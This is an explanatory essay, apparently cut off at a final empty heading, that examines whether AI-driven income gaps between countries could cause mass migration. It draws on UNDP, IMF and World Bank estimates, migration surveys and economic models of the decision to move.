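# Could Uneven Gains from AI Cause Large-Scale Migration?

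## The claim and the basic facts of migration

International migration is the movement of people from one country to live in another. People move to join relatives, to escape war or to study, and many move because the same work pays far better elsewhere. Artificial intelligence (AI) could widen income gaps between countries. Countries that develop the most capable systems, or use them first, may grow rich much faster than the rest. More people may then want to leave the slower-growing countries (the *sending countries*) for the faster-growing ones (the *destination countries*), perhaps in very large numbers.

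### Where the warning comes from

Philip Schellekens, chief economist for Asia and the Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), has made a prominent version of this claim. On 2 December 2025 UNDP published *The Next Great Divergence*, a report on AI and inequality between countries. Its principal author is Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). Schellekens told a press briefing in Geneva that the past fifty years of convergence between rich and poor countries were giving way to rising inequality, which would hurt rich countries too. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) quotes him as saying that if inequality keeps rising, the spillovers for security and "in terms of undocumented forms of migration, will also become more daunting".

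UNDP's own accounts of the report leave out migration. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the press release of the same day, covers lost jobs, data exclusion and the demand for energy and water. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, a set of slides on the report, describes a "capability gap" and a "vulnerability gap": richer countries have the infrastructure and skills to benefit from AI, while poorer ones have less money to cushion the disruption. Neither the slides nor UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article that restates the case for a general audience, mentions people moving in response. In UNDP's promotion of the report, the migration warning amounts to one spoken sentence, with no estimate of how many people might move and no account of how slower growth at home would lead them to move abroad. The warning may still be right, but testing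 it requires piecing together the mechanism from migration research, most of which is not about AI.

### The steps the claim needs

Five things have to happen for uneven gains from AI to cause large-scale migration.

1. AI widens the income gaps between countries. It might not, since cheap AI tutors, translators and diagnostic tools could also help poorer countries catch up, as UNDP grants.
2. More people want to move because of the wider gap. Some will not, because family, language or property holds them where they are.
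3. They can afford to go. The poorest often cannot, and slow growth at home does nothing to help them save the fare.
4. Employers or governments in the destination country admit them, or governments try to keep them out and fail. AI might reduce the demand for foreign workers in the same years that it makes moving more attractive.
5. The political reaction leaves the door open. Voters may respond to the first few years of higher arrivals by electing governments that shut it.

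Any of these steps can fail, and some work against each other. Stagnation in a sending country gives people a reason to leave but also takes away their means of doing so. A boom in a destination country raises wages there but also gives the government more money to spend on border control.

### How many people migrate now

The United Nations counts as an international migrant anyone who has moved to another country and lived there for a minimum time, usually twelve months, whatever their reason for moving or legal status. *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, puts the world's *migrant stock*, the number of such migrants at a given date, at 304 million in 2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population. In 1990 the figures were 154 million and 2.9 percent. The Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, gives 77.1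 million and 2.6 percent for 1960.

The share of people living abroad has risen by about one percentage point in more than sixty years. Income gaps between countries are already enormous. By UNDP's figures, income in Singapore is nearly two hundred times that in Afghanistan. If these gaps alone were enough to make people migrate, far more than one person in twenty-seven would live abroad.

Migrants have become more concentrated in high-income countries, which hosted half of all migrants in 1990 and about two-thirds in 2024. Over the same period, migrants' share of those countries' population doubled from 7.5 to 15.7 percent, while in low- and middle-income countries it fell slightly, from 1.8 to 1.5 percent. The United States has 52.4 million migrants, Germany 16.8 million and Saudi Arabia 13.7 million. However, many people who leave poor countries do not move to rich ones. UN DESA finds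 that 64 percent of migrants from sub-Saharan Africa live in another country in the region.

It is hard to tell from a stock how many people move in a given year, which is the *migration flow*. Flows are much harder to measure because governments count them differently or not at all. In 2005 Germany recorded 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded 12,300 departures to Germany. In *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, Gaskin and Abel (2026) trained neural networks to estimate the yearly flow between every pair of countries. The networks used economic, political and cultural data on each country and were trained to fit the available figures: UN stocks, European flow records, net migration (arrivals minus departures) and movements inferred from Facebook users' locations. By this estimate about 13 million people moved in 2000 and about 35 million in 2023, a rise from 0.2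 to 0.45 percent of the world's population.

These are a model's estimates, and they are least certain where records are poorest. They also overturn the impression of a stable migration rate given by earlier methods, which compared migrant stocks at five-year intervals. In LSE's *Global migration per year has nearly tripled since 2000, new study finds* (2026), Abel attributes the rise to demographic change and economic development more than to isolated crises. Since 2000 the total has fallen for a sustained period only twice, in the recession of 2008–09 and in the pandemic year of 2020. The first fall suggests that migrants respond to whether work is available at their destination.

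Some large migration corridors are not the ones that dominate Western politics. Since 2010, about 19 million people have moved from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By comparison, Gaskin and Abel count 13.6 million moves from Mexico to the United States since 1990.

### Wanting to move, being able to and being allowed to

Surveys of people's desire to migrate produce far larger numbers than migrant stocks or flows. Almost every year, the polling company Gallup asks adults around the world whether, "ideally, if you had the opportunity", they would like to move permanently to another country. Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* reports that 15 percent said yes in 2025. That is an estimated 900 million people, about three times the present migrant stock. The share was a record 16 percent from 2021 to 2024.

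*A global analysis of intentions to migrate* (Migali and Scipioni 2018), a study for the European Commission, concludes that the wish to migrate is better read as a sign of dissatisfaction with life than as potential migration. The wish to leave is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, at 33 percent, but it is also common where incomes are high, at 21 percent in the European Union and 20 percent in the United States and Canada. Among American women aged 15 to 44 it is 40 percent, which poverty relative to other countries can hardly explain.

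Gallup has also asked people who would like to move whether they plan to do so within twelve months, and asked those with plans whether they have made any preparations. The numbers fall sharply at each step. In interviews from around 2010, Esipova and Ray, in *Nearly 50 Million Worldwide Planning to Migrate Soon*, found about 630 million adults who wished to move, 48 million who planned to and 19 million who were taking steps such as applying for a visa or buying a ticket. For 2010 to 2015, *Less than 0.5 Per Cent of Adults Worldwide Actively Preparing to Migrate*, from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, puts the number preparing at 23 million.

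The drop from wishing to preparing is steep in poor countries too. Over the same years, according to Migali and Scipioni, more than a quarter of people in low-income countries wished to leave, 5 percent planned to, and under 1 percent were preparing to. These figures are old, but IOM found that the number of people planning to migrate predicted recorded flows fairly well. If AI does start to increase migration, a rise in plans and preparations would be better evidence of it than a rise in wishes.

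Part of the drop comes from people changing their minds. The rest comes from two separate obstacles. A farm labourer may want to go abroad but be unable to pay for the journey, or know nobody there who could help with finding work and housing. An engineer in the same country may have savings and contacts but still fail to get a visa. Researchers often call the first obstacle a lack of *capability*, which they distinguish from the *aspiration* to move. Governments impose the second, and they do so unevenly. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) finds that legal routes have widened more for people from higher-income countries and remain constrained for people from poorer ones. Richer economies abroad most directly affect the aspiration to move, and do not themselves remove either obstacle.

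*Migration pressure* is the number of people who would move at current income gaps if entry were allowed, whether or not they do move. Nobody can observe it directly, but Gallup's 900 million is a rough stand-in. That figure overcounts by including people who would stay home once they faced the cost of moving, and undercounts because the word "permanently" excludes people who want to earn foreign wages for a few years and then return. People may also adjust their wishes to what seems possible. Migali and Scipioni, citing the economists Clemens and Pritchett, say that respondents who believe they can never leave tend to undervalue what they would earn abroad.

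In *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, Ray and Pugliese calculate how populations would change if every adult who wanted to migrate did so. For each country, they take the number of adults who would like to move in, subtract the number who would like to move out, and divide by the adult population. Canada's adult population would grow by 225 percent and that of the United States by 37 percent, while Sierra Leone would lose 81 percent of its people aged 15 to 29. Gallup does not present these figures as a forecast. The gap between them and actual migration gives some idea of how much cost, law and changes of mind limit migration.

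The United States is the leading AI power, but the surveys show that its appeal to would-be migrants has been falling, which fits poorly with the claim about AI. Of those who would like to move, 24 percent named it as their first choice in 2007–2009 and 15 percent in 2025. In Honduras the figure fell from 71 to 36 percent in a single year. Ray and Pugliese note that the latest decline coincided with changes in American immigration policy. Any gains AI has brought to American incomes so far have not been enough to offset the other things would-be migrants care about.

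### Which kinds of migration respond to income

Official statistics sort migrants by their legal grounds for entry. Labour migrants come for a job, family migrants to join or accompany a relative, and students to take a course. Refugees have received protection from persecution or war, and asylum seekers have applied for it and are waiting for a decision. Irregular migration cuts across these groups because the term describes a breach of the rules, whatever the motive. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and colleagues (2022), in *Migration*, list three forms: crossing a border without permission, staying after a visa expires, and breaking a visa's conditions, for instance by working too many hours on a student permit. Migration statistics do not class refugees and asylum seekers as irregular, though people often do in political arguments.

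Most people who settle in rich countries do not enter as workers. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mainly high-income economies, reports that its members received 6.2 million new permanent migrants in 2024. Of these, 44 percent came for family reasons, 17 percent for work and 13 percent on humanitarian grounds. Another 19 percent moved within free-movement areas such as the European Economic Area, where they did not have to give a reason.

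Income gaps affect labour migration most directly, and the 17 percent figure understates its importance. The family category includes spouses and children who arrive with a worker. The total also excludes temporary workers, and OECD countries issued about 2.3 million temporary work permits in 2024, more than twice the number of permanent labour migrants. Free movement, which requires no visa, also responds to income. Gaskin and Abel estimate that about 20 million people have moved from Eastern to Western Europe since 1990, and that movement within Europe rose steadily after the European Union expanded eastwards. Family migration follows labour migration after a delay. Students are a mixed case, since some come for the degree and others for access to the job market.

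Refugees respond least to differences in income. They leave because of war or persecution, although income may influence where they go if they have any choice. A forecast based on AI and wages is therefore of little use for predicting their movements. By UN DESA's count, one in six international migrants in 2024 had fled across a border or needed international protection.

Even labour migration can change sharply for reasons unrelated to income gaps between countries. Permanent labour migration to OECD countries fell by 21 percent in 2024, while humanitarian migration rose by 23 percent. Income gaps barely change in a year, so the fall in labour migration probably reflects employers' demand or government policy.

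Schellekens spoke only of undocumented migration, which grows when people want to move and can pay for the journey but cannot enter legally. IOM argues that closing legal routes pushes migrants onto irregular ones without stopping them, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it exists to promote orderly migration. Whether or not IOM is right, the warning contains an economic prediction, that AI will widen income gaps, and a political one, that rich countries will not open enough legal routes to meet the resulting demand.

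## How far AI could widen income gaps between countries

AI can widen the income gap between two countries while making both richer, if the richer one gains more. Most published estimates describe this case, and the widening they project over a decade is small compared with existing gaps. AI would widen the gaps greatly only if it made some poor countries poorer in absolute terms or let one leading country grow many times faster than the rest.

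### The IMF's model

In a 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues estimate how much AI will raise each region's output over ten years. They begin with *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. An AI tool that lets an accountant do four hours' work in three raises this productivity. They take a benchmark from earlier IMF simulations of AI's effect on British productivity, then adjust it for each region using three factors.

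*AI exposure* is the share of a country's work that AI could do or change. Cerutti and colleagues measure it as the share of workers in occupations that score above the median on an index of overlap between AI's abilities and those the job requires. In sectors that sell mainly within the country, such as shops, schools and hospitals, that share is 67 percent in the United States and 47 percent in low-income countries. In farming, manufacturing and other traded sectors, it is 43 percent in the United States and 17 percent in low-income countries.

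*AI preparedness* is a country's readiness to use AI. The IMF scores it from 0 to 1, based on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, and low-income countries average 0.35.

The third factor, *access*, covers chips, data centres and data. It equals 1 where nothing restricts them, which is the assumption for every region in the main scenario. The full calculation is:

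productivity gain = benchmark gain × access × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark country's exposure × preparedness)

The effects of exposure to AI and preparedness for it multiply, so moderate disadvantages in each combine into a larger one. In sectors that sell at home, low-income countries have 70 percent of the US level of exposure and 45 percent of the US level of preparedness, which gives them a productivity gain about a third as large as the US gain.

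Cerutti and colleagues feed the gains into a model of the world economy in which households save and spend, firms invest, and regions trade. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital, and output rises more than it would from productivity alone. Because the size of the benchmark is so uncertain, they run the model twice, with American productivity rising by 4.3 percent over ten years in the high case and 1.5 percent in the low case.

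| Region | Output gain after ten years, high (low) case, percent | Rise in US output relative to the region's, high case, percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 (1.8) | – |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 (1.6) | 0.7 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 (1.5) | 1.0 |
| China | 3.5 (1.2) | 1.8 |
| Emerging markets: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 3.2 (1.1) | 2.1 |
| Emerging markets: rest of Asia, Russia | 3.0 (1.0) | 2.3 |
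| Low-income countries | 2.7 (0.9) | 2.6 |
| Rest of the world, mainly poorer countries | 2.2 (0.7) | 3.1 |

The "low-income" group consists of only eight countries, among them Bangladesh, Nigeria and Cambodia. Most of the poorest countries fall into the last row.

### What the model implies for the income gap

AI barely changes the ratio between American incomes and those in low-income countries, even though the American gain is twice as large. After ten years, AI raises output by 5.4 percent in the United States and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. American output is therefore 2.6 percent higher relative to theirs than it would have been without AI (1.054 / 1.027 = 1.026), or 0.9 percent higher in the low case. If Americans earned ten times as much as people in some poor country, AI would make that 10.26 times. The income gap between the richest and poorest countries today is nearly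 two-hundredfold.

Ordinary growth changes the income ratio more than AI would. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts potential growth in the 2020s, before any effect of AI, at 4.1 percent a year in emerging and developing economies and 1.2 percent in advanced ones. At those rates the poorer group gains almost 3 percent on the richer one every year, so the IMF's high case would delay its catching up by less than a year. These averages overstate how fast the poorest countries are catching up, because China and India raise the group's average and because income per person rises more slowly than total output where population grows quickly.

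Restrictions on chips and data would widen the gap. In a second scenario, Cerutti and colleagues assume that limited access halves the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China. Output gains in these countries fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The ratio of American output to that of low-income countries then rises by roughly 3.6 percent. In a third scenario, poorer countries raise their preparedness to the level of the best performer in their group. This narrows the difference in gains, but much of it remains.

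The benchmark estimate of AI's productivity gain matters more than any of these adjustments, and economists' estimates differ about tenfold. Cerutti and colleagues compare two that use the same framework. Acemoglu expects AI to take over 4.6 percent of tasks profitably and raise American productivity by 0.7 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel put the share of tasks at 30 percent and the median productivity gain at 6.8 percent, with estimates as high as 12.4 percent. If output gains grew in proportion to productivity gains, even the highest estimate would raise American output by only about 7 percent relative to that of low-income countries.

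All these estimates predate the AI systems of late 2026 and draw on experiments from around 2023, in which people used AI for single tasks such as drafting text or writing code. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own have improved quickly since then. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks these systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The World Bank cites a study that credits AI with lifting American labour productivity in 2026 to 2.2 percent above a forecast from January 2020. If that is right, the United States may already have matched the ten-year gain in the IMF's low case.

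The World Bank's own range is wider. In its most optimistic scenario for productivity, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in emerging and developing ones. Poorer countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 points a year to 1.3. After ten years at those rates, the gap in total output would be about 17 percent wider than without AI, but narrower than at the start. People thinking of emigrating compare the incomes they can see, so in this scenario AI would mainly make the incentive to leave shrink more slowly, rather than increase it. Countries with fast-growing populations are the exception. Where the population grows by 2 percent a year, a 1.3-point lead in output growth probably means falling further behind per person.

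### What the data show so far

In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) looked for AI's effect on growth in 16 industries across 56 economies. Their data covered 2022–23, when the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) took off. They reasoned that if AI was raising growth, industries that can use it heavily, such as finance, should have grown faster than industries that cannot, such as construction, and that this gap should have been wider in countries well prepared for AI. Comparing industries within each country removes the effects of economy-wide events, such as a recession.

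Gambacorta and colleagues found that when a country's preparedness for AI was one standard deviation higher, growth in a highly exposed industry (at the 90th percentile) rose by about two percentage points more than in a barely exposed one (at the 10th). They then calculated how the same increase in preparedness would affect each country's growth, given its mix of industries. The effect was smallest in Cambodia. It was 0.6 percentage points larger in the average advanced economy and 0.4 points larger in the average emerging economy. If that 0.2-point difference between advanced and emerging economies lasted ten years, it would widen the income gap between them by about 2 percent, close to the IMF's high case. However, Gambacorta and colleagues claim only a short-run effect.

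Two percentage points of extra growth is a lot to attribute to a technology that many firms had barely begun to use. Countries that score well on preparedness also tend to be rich and well governed, and other factors, such as higher interest rates, may have favoured finance and information services there in 2023. The study provides stronger evidence that richer countries have the right industries for AI than that AI had already made them grow faster.

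The gap in AI use is much wider. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT by April 2025, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries did. Lower-middle-income countries stood at 4.7 percent and the upper-middle-income group at 5.8 percent, though that last figure is too low because the data miss much of China. An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the share of jobs suited to AI was only three times as high. Differences in the kind of work people do therefore explain only part of the gap.

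The gap in AI use between firms in richer and poorer countries depends on what they use AI for. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five employees in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. In the developing countries, 20 percent of firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, which can take over whole processes, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. Among firms with 20 or more workers, those figures were 14 and 42 percent. The survey misses most of the workforce in poorer countries, where nearly nine in ten people work in businesses with fewer than ten workers.

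The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between advanced and developing economies to slower adoption. It expects the gap in the share of people using AI to grow from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035, unless use rises far faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, which it considers unlikely. Ownership of the computers used for AI is even more uneven. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent.

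Some countries can gain from AI by making the hardware, even if they use little AI themselves. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. The outlook for low-income countries with less exposure to AI weakened. These figures cover only one quarter, but they suggest that new gaps could open among developing countries as well as between rich and poor ones.

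### The case for convergence

Optimists about poor countries put their hopes in AI adoption, which can change quickly. These countries have few trained teachers, doctors and agricultural advisers, and training more takes decades. AI can deliver some of that expertise over a phone. If a shortage of expertise is what holds these economies back, AI should be worth more to them than to countries with plenty of experts.

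Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes this argument in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). It estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 18.7 percent in high-income countries. Only 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. This difference could also widen the income gap, because automation is one of the ways rich countries would raise their output.

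A few AI tools have done well in trials. Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gave pupils in Ghana the equivalent of nearly an extra year of learning when they used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. It cost about five dollars per pupil. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased cassava leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. AI has also become cheaper. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of the same amount of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents. Poor countries have skipped stages of development before. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that brought payments and loans by phone to people who had never lived near a bank branch.

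Evidence is scarcer beyond individual trials. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses improved results for owners who were already doing well but worsened them for struggling owners, because the struggling owners more often followed generic advice that did not suit them. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and two-thirds lack a consistent internet connection.

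Better schooling also takes longer to raise incomes than automation does. A ten-year-old who learns more mathematics this year will not earn more for a decade, whereas an American firm that automates its accounts gains immediately. Rich countries can buy the same cheap tutors and diagnostic tools, too. Incomes will converge only if poor countries gain proportionally more, and the adoption figures do not yet show that happening.

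### How AI could make poor countries poorer

In the estimates above, AI raises output everywhere. But Cerutti and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Alonso and others in which better robots benefit advanced countries and can reduce output in developing ones, especially when the robots replace unskilled workers.

AI could widen income gaps by drawing investment away from poorer countries. If it raises returns in countries with chips, power and skilled staff, investors may build a data centre there instead of a factory somewhere poorer. Workers in the poorer country would then have less equipment to work with, which would hold down their wages. According to the World Bank, five American companies will spend about $775 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina. But some middle-income countries also attract data-centre investment, and Brazil, Thailand, India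 and Malaysia are among the ten largest recipients of it from abroad.

AI could also widen income gaps through trade, by worsening some countries' *terms of trade*, the price of their exports relative to the price of their imports. If robots make clothing cheap to produce in rich countries, countries that rely on clothing exports will earn less for each shipment and can afford fewer imports, even if they produce as much as before.

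The IMF's model predicts the opposite on both counts. AI brings large productivity gains to services that rich countries do not trade, such as schooling and health care. Those services become cheaper, rich countries' currencies lose value in real terms, and poor countries can buy more with their exports. Rich countries' current accounts also strengthen, meaning that on balance they draw less on foreign savings. The disagreement is largely about which sectors will gain most from AI. Poor countries face less competition from AI if it mostly improves office work and local services than if it becomes able to run factories cheaply.

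That second possibility would also take away the advantage of low wages. Several Asian countries grew richer by exporting factory goods made with cheap labour, and others hoped to do the same or to sell services such as call centres. The World Bank warns that smarter robots could make low labour costs less important, and expects AI to favour economies with plenty of capital. A country that has not yet industrialised would lose more in future growth than in present income, so the income gap its people had expected to close would stay open.

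In the World Bank's rapid-progress scenario, which includes breakthroughs in AI for physical work, more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed to AI by 2035, compared with 25 percent in its moderate scenario. Under the IMF's formula, higher exposure would increase poor countries' gains. In the work by Alonso and others, however, the losses come from machines replacing unskilled workers. Exposure measures how much work AI can affect, so it cannot show who would receive the resulting income.

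So far AI has disrupted poor countries less than rich ones. The World Bank cites a study of job postings in 84 economies, which found that after ChatGPT's release, employers in high-income countries advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily replace. In other countries the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

### If one country outgrows the rest

Income gaps could widen far more if AI comes to do most work, including physical work. A shortage of workers now limits growth, because each additional machine adds less output when there are no more people to operate it. If machines could operate themselves and build more machines, that limit would weaken, and output might grow by tens of percent a year. None of the estimates above allows for this.

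Income gaps could widen far more if AI replaces the need for workers instead of merely helping them. Suppose a leading country grows by 20 percent a year and the rest of the world by 4 percent. After ten years, the ratio between their outputs would more than quadruple, compared with a rise of 2.6 percent in the IMF's high case. These growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

Income gaps could widen even if other countries were not shut out of AI, because faster growth turns a short delay into a large gap. If a follower copies everything the leader does two years late, and both grow by 3 percent a year, the leader is 6 percent richer at any given time. With the same delay, the leader is 69 percent richer if both grow by 30 percent a year, and four times as rich if output doubles every year. The gap shrinks again if the leader slows down and the follower catches up.

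Several assumptions have to hold at once. AI and robots must be able to do nearly all the work that production requires, since any work they cannot do will limit output. Shortages of energy, minerals, land or building permits must not limit it either. If minerals ran short, poor countries that export them might share in the boom. The leading country must also keep most of the gains at home, through control of the chips and data centres or through the profits its companies earn abroad. The IMF's model leaves out these foreign profits because it has no foreign ownership.

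America's share of computing power makes the assumption about control more plausible, but the record of copying makes it less so. Cerutti and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap with American rivals despite export controls, using cheaper training methods, and released its model openly. Participants in an IMF workshop in December 2025 considered a fast transformation of the world economy possible. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note on their discussions, concludes that the speed and breadth of AI's spread will shape the outcome more than the abilities of the most advanced systems alone. On that view, one country could still pull far ahead, but only if it advanced faster than its technology spread to others.

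The raise a migrant would get by moving could also be much smaller than the gap in output per person. If machines do most of the work in the leading country, much of its income will go to the people who own them, while a newcomer without capital would earn only the local wage. There are already small signs of such a shift. According to the World Bank, each doubling of a region's AI innovation in the European Union goes with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 percent in the share of income that workers receive.

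## How income gaps turn into migration

Economists usually model migration as a choice in which people weigh what they could earn abroad against what they earn at home and the cost of moving. In these models, the income gap that the IMF expects AI to open would raise migration from a poor country to a rich one by 1 to 21 percent. If the rich country became five times richer while the poor country's income stayed the same, migration would roughly double in some versions of the model, and almost everyone would leave the poor country in others.

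### What a worker gains by moving

The *place premium* is how much more the same worker earns in one country than in another. The gap in average income between two countries is a poor measure of what a migrant gains, because it also reflects differences in workers' skills. Americans earn more than Nigerians partly because they have had more schooling, and a Nigerian who moves to Houston brings only her own schooling.

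In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett estimated the wage premium for working in the United States by comparing immigrants there with similar workers in their home countries, using pay data on over two million formal-sector workers in 43 countries. The premium was highest for Nigeria, at 8.4 times the home wage. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) estimated that the barriers keeping low-skilled men in 42 countries out of the American labour market, from distance to visa rules, cost each man more than 13,700 dollars a year on average.

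If the IMF is right, AI would add little to gains of this size. In the IMF's high case, a premium of 8.4 would rise to about 8.6 if wages followed output. Few people who have stayed at home so far would leave because of such a small increase.

The place premium is hard to measure because migrants are not typical of the people they leave behind. They may be more ambitious or more able than neighbours with the same schooling, in which case they would have earned more even at home. Simply comparing migrants' incomes with those of their neighbours would then overstate how much migrants gain by moving.

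A visa lottery removes this problem. New Zealand admits a fixed number of Tongans each year and draws names at random because more apply than it will take. In *How important is selection?*, McKenzie, Stillman and Gibson (2010) compared migrants who had won the draw with applicants who had lost it. Because both groups wanted to go and only chance separated them, they had the same skills and ambition on average before the draw. A later difference in their incomes must therefore come from the opportunity to move.

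Some winners stayed in Tonga, and they may have differed from the winners who left. The usual correction, called an *instrumental variables* estimate, is to compare all the winners with all the losers, then divide the difference in average income by the share of winners who moved. If winners earned 60 dollars a week more on average and 60 percent of them had moved, the estimate would be that moving raised income by 100 dollars a week.

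McKenzie, Stillman and Gibson also surveyed Tongans who had never applied, which let them check the methods that researchers use when there is no lottery. Those methods overstated the gain from migration by 20 to 82 percent. The migrants had better skills than non-applicants, including skills that do not show up in survey data. The two most accurate methods were tracking how each person's income changed, and matching migrants with similar non-migrants and then correcting for the remaining differences.

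McKenzie and the other researchers surveyed only 438 households in Tonga, and the sample was not representative. Migrants from other countries may also differ less from the people who stay. But even if the Nigerian figure overstated the gain by 82 percent, a Nigerian worker would still earn about five times as much in the United States. The gains from moving are real and large, so something else must keep most people at home.

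### A model of the choice

Suppose a worker in a poor country can stay or move to one of several richer countries. Grogger and Hanson (2011), in *Income maximization and the selection and sorting of international migrants*, give each option a value:

value = α × (income there − cost of moving there) + personal taste

Staying costs nothing. The number α (alpha) is the weight people give to money compared with everything else. Personal taste covers whatever makes one person more likely to leave than a neighbour with the same prospects, such as a love of adventure or having no sick parent to look after. Without it, people with the same prospects would either all leave or all stay.

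Each person picks the option with the highest value. Researchers cannot observe tastes, so they assume that tastes vary at random along a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution. They use this curve because it leads to a simple result, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. The share of people who pick an option is proportional to the exponential (exp) of its value without the taste term. Dividing the share who move to a given country by the share who stay gives the odds of moving there:

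odds of moving = exp[α × (income abroad − income at home − cost of moving)]

In this logit model, if α is 0.06 per thousand dollars, each extra $1,000 in the income gap multiplies the odds of migrating by exp(0.06), or about 1.06, however wide the gap already is.

The fare, separation from family, a foreign language and the difficulty of getting a visa all discourage people from moving. Mayda (2004), in *International Migration*, accounts for the visa separately by multiplying the income abroad by the chance that the country will let the migrant stay. A wage of 50,000 dollars with a one-in-ten chance of staying then counts as 5,000 dollars.

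Many economists prefer a version in which people respond to proportional gains, so that going from 2,000 to 4,000 dollars is worth as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. Income then enters the model as a logarithm, and the odds depend on the ratio between the two incomes:

odds of moving = (income abroad ÷ income at home)^e × a factor for the cost of moving

The exponent *e* is the *income elasticity of migration*, the percentage change in migration that goes with a one percent change in the income ratio. (Strictly, it applies to the odds, but where few people emigrate the odds and the number of migrants change by nearly the same percentage.)

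The two versions, one based on the dollar gap between incomes and the other on their ratio, differ most when both countries grow. If incomes of $50,000 and $2,000 both double, the ratio stays at 25, so the ratio version predicts no change in migration. The dollar gap doubles from $48,000 to $96,000, so the dollar version predicts a large increase.

Incomes in third countries do not affect the odds in either version. If American incomes jump, the model predicts that the United States will attract the same proportion of people who would have stayed at home as of people who would have gone to Canada or Germany. In reality, Canada would probably lose a larger proportion of its migrants because it resembles the United States more closely. Migrants whom AI diverts from one rich country to another do not add to the world total. Grogger and Hanson's main estimate hardly changed when they left out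 each destination in turn, so the simplification probably causes little error at the income differences they studied.

### Whether people respond to ratios or to dollars

Grogger and Hanson tested the two versions against data on the number of migrants from 102 countries living in 15 rich countries in 2000. They used the migrants' education to distinguish between the versions.

In a made-up example of the test, a labourer earns 2,000 dollars in a poor country and 30,000 in a rich one, while a graduate earns 6,000 and 60,000. Moving would multiply the labourer's income by 15 and the graduate's by 10, so if people respond to ratios, labourers should be more likely to leave. But the labourer would gain 28,000 dollars and the graduate 54,000, so if people respond to dollar gains, graduates should be more likely to leave. Real countries mostly follow this pattern, with a higher ratio of skilled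 to unskilled pay in poor countries and a larger dollar gap in rich ones.

In nearly all the sending countries, better-educated people were more likely to have left, as the dollar version predicts. The migrants' destinations also fit the dollar version. The United States and Canada, where skilled workers earn much more than unskilled ones, had 51 percent of all immigrants in OECD countries but 66 percent of those with more than twelve years of schooling. These figures include the few immigrants in Mexico. If AI raises pay mainly for skilled workers in the leading countries, the dollar version implies that educated people will make up a larger share of the migrants to those countries.

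Grogger and Hanson estimated α in three ways that should agree if the model is right. Comparing the education of migrants with that of people who stayed gave 0.072 per thousand dollars. Comparing the education of migrants in different destinations gave 0.060. Using the total number of migrants gave 0.018, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

They attribute the low third figure to moving costs that they could not measure. If costs are higher where income gaps are wider, income will seem to matter less than it does. Comparing graduates with labourers who made the same move avoids this problem, because any cost that both groups face cancels out. But this comparison measures how income affects the mix of migrants, so using 0.060 or 0.072 to predict how many people will move relies on the model's assumption that the same α governs both.

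The ratio version did worse. Its estimate from the total number of migrants was −0.435, which would mean that people are less likely to move when they stand to gain more in proportion to their income.

That result does not prove that people respond to dollar gaps rather than ratios. Graduates can more easily pay for the journey, and many countries give them visas more readily. Labourers might respond to ratios, as the log formula implies, and still be unable to leave. Grogger and Hanson acknowledge that their ratio version leaves out limits on borrowing, and they had only rough measures of immigration policy. They also concede that the dollar version is unrealistic in assuming that an extra thousand dollars matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

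### How strongly migration responds

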